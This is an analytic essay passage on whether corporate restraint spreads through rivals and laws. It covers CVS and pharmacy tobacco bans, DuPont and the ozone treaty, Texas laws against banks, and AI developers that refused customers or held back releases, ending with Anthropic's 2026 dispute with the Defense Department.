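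In the market with conditional promises, 52 percent of people stayed out whatever the others did, 24 percent took part regardless, and 23 percent set a condition. The most common conditions were that 50 or 60 percent of the others stay out. Since 52 percent were already staying out, everyone who had asked for 50 percent or less joined them. That raised the share staying out to about 63 percent, which met the condition of those who had asked for 60. In the end, 75 percent stayed out.

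The same promises would have achieved little if fewer people had stayed out regardless of what others did. If only 30 percent had done so, and the people who set conditions had still required the same shares of others to stay out, no more than about 35 percent would have stayed out in total.

### How far this applies to firms

The experiments are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. Ziegler and colleagues' participants were mostly students, averaging 21 years old, who played for small sums. They traded anonymously, so nobody could win customers or recruits by refusing. Real managers have reputations to protect, but they also answer to shareholders and may lose their jobs if they give up too much profit.

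The vaccine market also made replacement unusually easy, because anyone could take over a refused trade at once. Real rivals may take over far fewer of the sales a firm refuses, as Milwaukee's other gun dealers did after Badger Guns & Ammo changed its practices. Riehm and colleagues also enforced every conditional promise automatically, whereas real firms have to watch one another, and a rival may break its promise before anyone notices.

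### Competition and cheaper conduct

A laxer rival can also undercut a firm, a pressure that participants in these experiments did not face. Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it when they are richer. If one factory hires children at lower wages, it can cut its prices. Other factories then have to match those prices, so their owners' incomes fall and they become less willing to pay for adult labor. Owners who still refuse to hire children may go out of business.

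The argument also implies that misconduct will spread when it lowers a company's costs. A bribe that gets a company out of paying a tax does this, so its competitors have to pay bribes too. A bribe paid on top of the full tax raises the company's costs, which gives the company a reason to complain to the police. However, Shleifer notes that this second kind of bribe is also common, perhaps because officials in some countries have to buy their jobs and recover the money from bribes.

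On this view, campaigners will have more success with firms that earn comfortable profits. Shleifer's example is Nike, whose brand lets it charge enough to afford better conduct. He doubts that appeals to conscience can do much where competition has removed such profits, and he expects regulation to be difficult there too. He is more hopeful about the long run, though that is little help to a firm deciding whether to hold back this year. Competition makes societies richer, he argues, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

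The main reply to Shleifer is Dewatripont and Tirole's finding that fierce competition need not lower a firm's standards. In their model, if prices can move freely and certain other conditions hold, each firm's choice is independent of its rivals' choices, so neither laxity nor restraint spreads. When prices are fixed and buyers prefer laxer sellers, firms' choices reinforce one another. For example, if the government sets the fee, a doctor who refuses unnecessary antibiotics can't keep patients by charging less, but fewer patients will leave if the doctor next door refuses too. In response to their work, *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* argues that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, and so produce too little ethical conduct even when some suppliers are highly ethical.

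Experiments give Shleifer's argument only partial support. Ziegler and colleagues describe a study by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which fair and unfair products both stayed on the market. Swiss consumers chose the fair option 14 percentage points less often in a market than when deciding alone, and that difference was not consistently significant. Careful firms can therefore keep some customers when a cheaper, more harmful product is available.

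### When firms copy the promise

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program shows that firms can copy a promise without copying the conduct. The American industry's trade association adopted this environmental and safety code in the late 1980s, after the deadly gas leak in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than chemical companies outside the program.

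This shows that a long list of members is poor evidence of restraint. It doesn't prove that joining slowed the members down, because firms with worse records may have had more reason to join. If a firm can join without changing what it does, it gets some of the credit that careful members earn, and those members then have less reason to keep holding back. In the threshold model, promises that require no change could persuade other firms to sign while hardly reducing harm.

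### When many banks leave coal

The direct effect of restraint can also depend on how many firms join. A coal company that loses one bank can usually borrow the same money from another, so D should be close to 1. But banks limit how much they will lend to one borrower or industry. Suppose ten banks each lend a coal company $100 million, and none will go above $120 million. If one leaves, the other nine can replace its loan. If two leave, the remaining eight can lend at most $960 million, so the company's borrowing falls by $40 million. Each further departure reduces it by another $120 million, which is more than the departing bank originally lent.

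The first bank to leave can therefore truthfully say that its exit changed nothing, even though later exits would have achieved less without it. If six banks leave, the other four can replace only $80 million of the lost $600 million, so D falls to 0.13.

Green and Vallee studied banks that restricted lending to coal companies. Companies that had relied on those banks ended up with less total debt than companies that had not, so other lenders did not fill the whole gap. This does not necessarily mean that less coal was burned, since a company short of money could sell a power plant to an owner with other lenders.

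### Why gun retailers followed and pharmacies did not

Walmart, Kroger and L.L. Bean quickly followed Dick's in raising the minimum age for gun buyers, but Walgreens and the other big pharmacy chains kept selling cigarettes after CVS stopped. Public anger after the Parkland shooting is one likely reason for the difference, since no comparable event preceded CVS's decision. But Cabela's and Bass Pro did not follow Dick's, which suggests that cost also mattered, because both chains depended on gun owners. The retailers that followed Dick's did not, and they gave up only their youngest gun buyers. A pharmacy that copied CVS would have lost all its tobacco sales, just as smokers were switching to it from CVS. Shleifer's point about comfortable profits explains the difference less well, since Walgreens could probably have afforded to stop. It may have had less to gain than CVS, whose prescription-drug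 business also benefited from the decision.

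## Whether governments follow, hold off or retaliate

When rivals won't copy a firm that holds back, a government can make them. Since CVS stopped selling tobacco, for example, Massachusetts, New York and Maine have banned its sale in all pharmacies. A law binds every seller in its territory, so a small change in the chance of passing one can matter more than the sales the firm gave up. Restraint can raise that chance by showing legislators that a rule is practical, or lower it if voters conclude that the problem is being solved without a law. In some places, politicians have instead punished firms for holding back.

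### Why a careful firm may want a law

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose three firms choose how much to sell, as in Cournot's model, and each sells 30 units at a profit of $30 a unit. One is considering safeguards that would add $4 to its unit cost.

| Who pays for safeguards | The firm's sales | The firm's profit |
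|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | $900 |
| Only this firm, $4 a unit | 27 | $729 |
| All three by law, $4 a unit | 29 | $841 |
| All three by law, $4 for this firm and $8 for its rivals | 31 | $961 |

Before the firm adopts the safeguards, a law requiring every firm to pay $4 for them would cut its profit from $900 to $841, so it has reason to oppose one. Once it has adopted them, the same law would raise its profit from $729 to $841. But it would earn even more by dropping the safeguards, so it will want the law only if something keeps it from dropping them, such as a public promise or a factory it has already rebuilt. In the last row, the safeguards cost its rivals twice as much, perhaps because the firm has better technology. The law then raises its profit above even what it would earn in a market with no safeguards.

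Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described the politics of such laws in the same year. Baptists campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the law shut their legal competitors for a day. The moralists make a law respectable, and the profiteers have money to help get it passed.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make foam. DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile urged Congress to wait two or three years for the science.

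Some of DuPont's customers decided to stop using CFCs in sprays before any national rule required it. Johnson Wax, a consumer-products company, announced its decision in 1975. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed phasing out nonessential aerosol uses. But Oregon also banned CFC sprays in 1975, so the companies may have been anticipating a law as much as prompting one. European governments rejected the American approach. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

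By the early 1980s DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available. Then in 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions, arguing that only cooperation among countries would be effective. It said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had an incentive to produce them. It still saw no immediate danger from CFCs, and it kept selling them.

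Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from the limits. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the industry had too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies would be able to make them. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy", which is close to Yandle's description.

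DuPont decided to stop making CFCs only after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In early March 1988 its chairman still said that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Three senators had recently written to remind the company of its old promise. Then an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated areas, and within about a week DuPont announced a complete phase-out, without giving an end date.

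So the usual lesson, that a company held back and governments followed, fits only the last part of this history. In June 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to that change, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had called DuPont's announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes were on the way. But governments had read the same scientific report as DuPont, and a manager at the British producer ICI said it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear. Falkner (2005) also stresses the industries that used CFCs, whose role grew once the treaty was in force.

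DuPont led in developing substitutes but could lose that lead. Its main replacement for refrigeration still faced at least five years of safety tests, and competitors in the United States, Japan and elsewhere were developing their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently lost a promising solvent because it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. The law also brought DuPont less profit than it had hoped for. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water or not to clean them, and Congress taxed the windfall from CFCs that the limits had made scarce.

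A firm that helps bring about a law will also try to shape it. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to the ozone layer, and it resisted early limits on them. A Greenpeace critique, *Du Pont*, argued that the treaty protected the industry's profits by allowing HCFCs until 2040 and CFCs in developing countries until 2010. Even so, production of the most damaging chemicals fell faster than DuPont had expected. A company acting alone could hardly have achieved that while its competitors had spare capacity.

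### Which came first, CVS or the pharmacy bans

San Francisco banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2008, six years before CVS stopped, and Boston did the same later that year. The Boston campaign began when teenagers asked shops to remove tobacco voluntarily. The shops refused, according to the Center for Public Health Systems Science's *Regulating Pharmacy Tobacco Sales* (2014), so the teenagers turned to the city's health board. Independent pharmacies told the city they could afford to stop only if their competitors had to stop too. Walgreens sued San Francisco because the first version of its law exempted supermarkets with pharmacies, and the city removed the exemption.

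By February 2014, when CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco, 80 Massachusetts cities and towns had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies. The Associated Press (2014), using a lower count of towns, reported that these bans already covered more than 120 CVS stores. So CVS had seen how some of its stores managed without tobacco sales before it ended them everywhere else.

The number of bans grew after the announcement, but no faster than before. According to TobaccoFreeRx, a campaign site, 32 Massachusetts municipalities had bans in May 2012, so the state gained 48 in the next 21 months, or about 2.3 a month. Tompkins County, in New York, counted 161 such municipalities in December 2017, a gain of 81 in 46 months, or about 1.8 a month. As a share of the towns still without a ban, the pace was nearly constant, at around 0.7 percent a month in both periods, though it might have been expected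 to slow once the keenest towns had acted. CVS's example may have helped sustain the pace, but there is no sign in these counts that it increased it.

Massachusetts extended its ban on tobacco sales in pharmacies to the whole state in 2018, and New York followed in 2020, according to Counter Tobacco's *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies*. In Rhode Island, where CVS has its headquarters, a legislator proposed a ban soon after the company decided to stop selling tobacco. Independent pharmacies said they couldn't survive without the sales, according to Drug Store News' *R.I. bill banning tobacco sales faces backlash*. Rhode Island still had no statewide ban in April 2026.

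The clearest link between CVS and a law is in Maine, which passed its ban in 2025. In *Testimony of Rep. Matt Moonen*, Moonen (2025) told legislators that CVS and the supermarket chain Hannaford had already stopped, leaving "just Walgreens and Shaw's" as the main pharmacy retailers not moving that way. Each company that leaves a market removes a likely opponent of a ban. But a sponsor will use any helpful example, and Moonen's testimony doesn't show that the bill would have failed without the example of these companies. No study appears to have tested whether CVS's exit caused any of these laws. The federal ban on ephedra also came after large sellers had left, but regulators had proposed limits years earlier.

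A bill to ban tobacco sales in California pharmacies has stalled, even though few of them still sell it. *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 only about one in eight of the state's pharmacies sold tobacco, and Walgreens owned half of those. The bill passed the state Assembly by 64 votes to 4 in June 2025. Weeks later it fell one vote short of a majority in an eleven-member Senate committee, with five members in favor and three against. LegiScan's *CA AB957* (2025) records that the bill's author canceled another hearing in June 2026.

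CVS stood to gain from that bill, which would have bound Walgreens at no cost to CVS. Yet the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Cigarette and tobacco products* (2025) did not list CVS among the bill's supporters, and it recorded no opposition. The company has praised other limits on tobacco sellers, and CVS Health (2021) "applauded" the federal proposal to ban menthol cigarettes. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but praise takes little effort, and a company with a health business might offer it anyway.

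These laws also have limited benefit. Drugstores sold under 4 percent of the country's cigarettes, so even if a fifth of those sales had disappeared instead of moving to other shops, a nationwide drugstore ban would have cut total sales by less than 1 percent. The state bans do somewhat more because they also cover supermarkets with pharmacies.

### When restraint keeps a law away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model firms that hold back just enough that a law is not worth campaigning for. Suppose a factory's pollution does $100 million of harm a year. The people it harms could spend $30 million campaigning for a law that would halve the pollution. They would campaign, because the law would save them $50 million.

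If the factory first reduces the harm to just under $80 million, the law would save its opponents less than the $30 million a campaign would cost, so they give up the idea. The factory has then cut the harm by slightly more than 20 percent to avoid a required cut of 50 percent. If a campaign cost only $10 million, the factory would have to reduce the harm to just under $60 million to prevent it. If it cost more than $50 million, nobody would campaign and the factory could go on as before. Firms therefore hold back more when their opponents can organize cheaply.

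Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more when the threat increased. This is good evidence that firms respond to organized opponents, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prevent a law, because members of conservation groups can also sue a company, boycott it or embarrass it in the newspapers.

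In the example, the people harmed by the factory do slightly better without the law. They suffer just under $80 million of harm, whereas with the law they would have suffered $50 million of harm and paid $30 million for the campaign. If someone else, such as a charity, would have paid for the campaign, the factory's restraint leaves them worse off, with nearly $30 million more harm than under the law.

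Voluntary restraint is worse than a law if the firm can reverse its decision once its opponents have dispersed. Gordon and colleagues report that Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019, but that its new owner decided to resume. A law would have prevented that. And if voters worry less because one prominent firm has become more careful, its laxer rivals escape the law without changing anything.

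Sometimes, however, no law was likely in the first place. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines programs in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. It shows that a government may turn to these programs because political opposition has ruled out a tax, whereas earlier research had treated them as a way to head off a law. When a tax has been ruled out, even a weak program is a gain, and abolishing it wouldn't make the tax more likely.

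Removing CFCs from American aerosol sprays appears to have reduced the pressure to restrict their other uses. Public interest faded afterward, and a 1980 EPA proposal to restrict those uses was never adopted. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use from sprays. But scientists had also lowered their estimates of ozone loss in those years, and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules, so the change in sprays was at most one reason for the delay in wider restrictions.

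DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 was partly an attempt to hold off a stricter law. Its environmental manager believed that tough American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The treaty called for a 50 percent cut in CFCs, while the EPA wanted to eliminate them within about ten years. A firm can therefore help bring about one law to avoid another, and whether the public gains depends on which of them would have passed without the firm's support.

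### Texas and the banks

In 2021 Texas passed two laws against companies that limited their business with industries the state wanted to protect. Senate Bill 13 covered companies that "boycott" fossil fuel businesses. Senate Bill 19 excluded banks from state business if their policies restricted credit to gun businesses, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Texas Tax* explains. Both laws used government's power as a customer, which also mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

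Under the fossil fuel law, state funds generally had to sell their shares in a listed company that didn't end its boycott within 90 days. Companies with ten or more employees that wanted public contracts worth over $100,000 had to confirm that they would not boycott the industry, according to *Strike Two*, an account by the law firm Fenwick. The law made an exception for refusals with an "ordinary business purpose". A bank could therefore turn down an oil company that might not repay a loan, but it risked these penalties if it refused in order to reduce emissions. This gave banks a reason to describe any restraint as ordinary caution.

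The laws affected the market for municipal bonds, which towns, school districts and other public bodies issue to borrow money. Banks called underwriters buy the bonds and resell them to investors. Five of the largest underwriters left Texas after the laws took effect. They had handled about 35 percent of the debt, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*. Bond Case Briefs' *Red-State Republicans' War on ESG Will Have Losses on Both Sides* (2022) reports that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup lost market share over their gun policies.

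*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) found that borrowing costs rose for public bodies that had relied on the departed banks. Quartz's *Texas’ anti-ESG stance is costing municipalities millions* reported an average increase of 0.41 percentage points, or $41,000 a year on a loan of $10 million. With fewer banks competing, more borrowers negotiated with a single bank instead of holding an auction. Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they raised in the first eight months, or between 1 and 1.7 percent of the sum borrowed.

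Texas taxpayers therefore paid much of the cost of punishing the banks. The banks also lost business, which rivals without such policies could take, and this made their restraint less attractive to copy. The estimates don't show whether gun makers or oil companies found it easier to borrow, so we can't tell from them whether the laws undid the effect of the banks' restraint.

Other states took up the idea despite the cost. Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments* reports that legislators in 17 states had proposed or passed such laws by 2023. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG "Boycott" Law* describes the Texas fossil fuel law as a model for politically aligned states.

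A business group sued in 2024 after Texas blacklisted its members, and in early February 2026 federal judge Alan Albright struck down the fossil fuel law. He ruled that its definition of a boycott was too vague and that it violated freedom of speech by penalizing "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels" (Bloomberg Law, *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge*, 2026). The ruling blocks enforcement permanently unless a higher court reverses it, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Anti-ESG Law Blocked by Federal Judge*. The decision may make similar laws harder to write, but the case did not concern the gun law.

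### What makes each response more likely

A large firm has more influence on whether a law follows. When DuPont, with a quarter of the world's supply, said that CFCs would end, its customers had to plan for that whatever governments did. CVS sold so little of the country's tobacco that most smokers could ignore its decision to stop selling it. Retaliating against a large firm is also more expensive. Texas could have excluded a small bank with no noticeable effect on interest rates, but it excluded banks that handled a third of its bonds.

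A law restricting a product is easier to pass when the product has a good substitute, because fewer people lose from the law. CFCs made up so little of the price of a refrigerator that even a replacement costing several times as much hardly affected buyers. Without a substitute, the firms and workers who depend on the product have more reason to fight a law, and a modest voluntary cut may be enough to stop one. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate change to be harder than ozone because the costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

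Retaliation seems to depend most on whether the product divides the parties. The Senate approved the ozone treaty under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, and his Republican successor brought the American deadline forward to 1995. All six sponsors of California's pharmacy bill were Democrats, but only four members of the Assembly voted against it. Guns and fossil fuels are different because many voters see a refusal to finance them as taking a side. Politicians have much less to gain by punishing a bank that refuses to finance tobacco.

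## AI developers that refused customers or held back a release

Texas could punish banks for holding back because it was also their customer. The US Defense Department had the same power over Anthropic in 2026, when the company refused to allow two military uses of its AI. By then, AI developers had been turning away customers and withholding finished models for about eight years. In most cases someone else soon offered something similar, but it is much harder to tell whether the substitute did more harm.

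### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google's role became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

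The drone work continued. Google stayed until its contract ran out, which gave the department months to find other suppliers. By the end of 2019, the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over much of the project, so the diversion ratio, D, was probably close to 1 within about a year.

Maven later grew into a system that helps commanders choose targets, and American forces used it for air strikes in the Middle East in early 2024. If Google had stayed, its employees would probably have resisted that change. But the Defense Department could have given the targeting work to another company while Google went on labeling video, so Google's departure may have made little difference to what Maven became.

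Google kept selling ordinary cloud computing to the military, and in February 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. A year later, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all had AI contracts with the Defense Department, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

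### Facial recognition in 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their facial recognition businesses within four days of one another. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its system for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. IBM's announcement may have made it easier for the others to act, but all three faced the same public anger.

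The companies that refused to sell facial recognition to police gave up few sales. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police, so it had no such sales to give up. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied much of the police market and kept selling, so most police forces didn't have to switch suppliers.

The specialists' software was not necessarily less accurate. NEC and Idemia did well in government tests, whereas researchers had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in earlier face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Clearview raised a different concern, because it matched faces against billions of photos it had collected from websites without permission. Even a good algorithm can contribute to a wrongful arrest if police trust it too much. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he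 had not committed, after a search that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. The limits that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft adopted five months later would not have prevented the arrest even if they had already been in place, because the search did not use those companies' software.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible English. The company released only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

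By then, the public already had a model the same size as OpenAI's full model. Two researchers from Brown University had released it in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint had therefore kept a model like this from the public for about six months. The replacement was probably about as harmful as the original, since anyone could download either one and use it without supervision.

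One person, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy, did follow OpenAI's example. He had announced in June that he would release a replica of GPT-2, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His decision delayed a public replica by two months at most. When some banks stop lending to a coal company, the remaining banks can replace only part of the money, but a single downloadable model can serve everyone who wants it. If nine developers out of ten hold back but the tenth releases its model, the nine may achieve only a delay.

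### The chatbots that came before ChatGPT

Google announced the chatbot Meena in 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not give the public general access to either. Managers worried about false or offensive answers. A chatbot could also have hurt Google's reputation and search advertising, so Google's caution was partly self-interested. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up competition.

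OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about 18 months after Google announced LaMDA and only a few months after Anthropic decided to wait before releasing its own chatbot. Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to the public in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had a very large audience.

This is the clearest case in which a developer lost market share by holding back, though nobody knows whether an earlier release from Google or Anthropic would have been as popular. ChatGPT often made things up, but so did the chatbots its rivals released later, so it's unclear whether customers got a less safe product. A firm that holds back a product can also lose the people who most want to release it. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, frustrated by Google's caution, left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Character.AI was the more worrying substitute,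 because families later sued it over harm to teenagers, including suicides, though the lawsuits don't show that LaMDA would have been safer.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented case because it went to court. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the military to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision.

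In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

The department replied that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. It also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, pointed out that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked that conversation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told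 the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The two restrictions were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce through the software, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The department had worked under them for about two years, so keeping them did not end any use that Anthropic had previously allowed. The government then ended all the uses that Anthropic did allow.

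### The government's response

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government and would treat Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began cutting off Claude. In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two different laws.

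### Who took over Claude's work

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Trump's order. That morning its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized the threats against Anthropic, and OpenAI had said that it shared Anthropic's "red lines", Michigan Public reported. If OpenAI's contract protected those lines, the department had punished Anthropic for limits that it accepted from OpenAI. Amodei, whose company had just lost the customer to OpenAI, didn't believe that the contract protected them, and in a memo to his staff he called its safeguards "safety theater".

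Moving the work to other models took longer than signing the contract. The Defense Department had planned to finish by the end of August, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, but Claude was part of too many systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's estimate on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved. Palantir had switched months earlier from Claude to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, the project Google left when its contract expired in 2019. On October 5 the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)).

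After a little over seven months, D was therefore close to 1 for the work Claude had been doing. Anthropic had been happy to do most of that work, such as sorting intelligence. For the two uses it refused, the effect depends on whether its rivals allow them. In January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use", which suggests that at least some of the replacements come with fewer restrictions. But there is no public evidence that the department has used a rival's model for either purpose.

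It isn't clear that the substitutes are less safe either. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked new versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Both men had reason to present the change as a success, and neither gave error rates. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to restrictions on the military's own AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

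A worse substitute would also affect the two refused uses differently. If a rival's model made twice as many fatal mistakes in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic's refusal would increase harm once rivals supplied more than half of the refused use. Much of the harm from mass surveillance comes from the model working well. A weaker substitute would wrongly flag more people as suspects but reveal less about everyone else.

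### Customers and competitors

Anthropic's other customers reacted quickly. More than a hundred businesses told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, the investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten defense companies it backed had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Smaller AI companies also benefited. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that defense startups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

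Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September it said the label had already cost it billions, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was suing over these losses, so it had a reason to give high estimates.

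The punishment may also have discouraged other companies from following Anthropic's example. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. But some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their support might make it harder for their employers to accept the uses that Anthropic refused, but the employers would lose the contracts if they refused too.

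### Two courts disagree

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Who counts as a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
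| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down one label, the ban across all agencies and the bar on contractors | Left the other label in place |

The judges also drew different conclusions from the way Anthropic supplies its models. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The majority in Washington replied that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. By that reasoning, almost any developer that puts limits on its models could count as a risk. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated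 a national security threat".

Lin had blocked the measures before her since March 26, while the Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other label. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business and other agencies can buy it.

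### Mythos and the value of a head start

Some of those agencies were soon asking for more of Anthropic's technology. On April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations, for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. News outlets reported that month that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt that it really saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

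With a model like this, a small number of users would cause most of the harm, as with guns. Restricting access keeps the model from criminals while defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The benefit lasts until criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. If defenders repaired a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, they would repair 27 percent of the original weaknesses with a three-month head start and 52 percent with a seven-month one.

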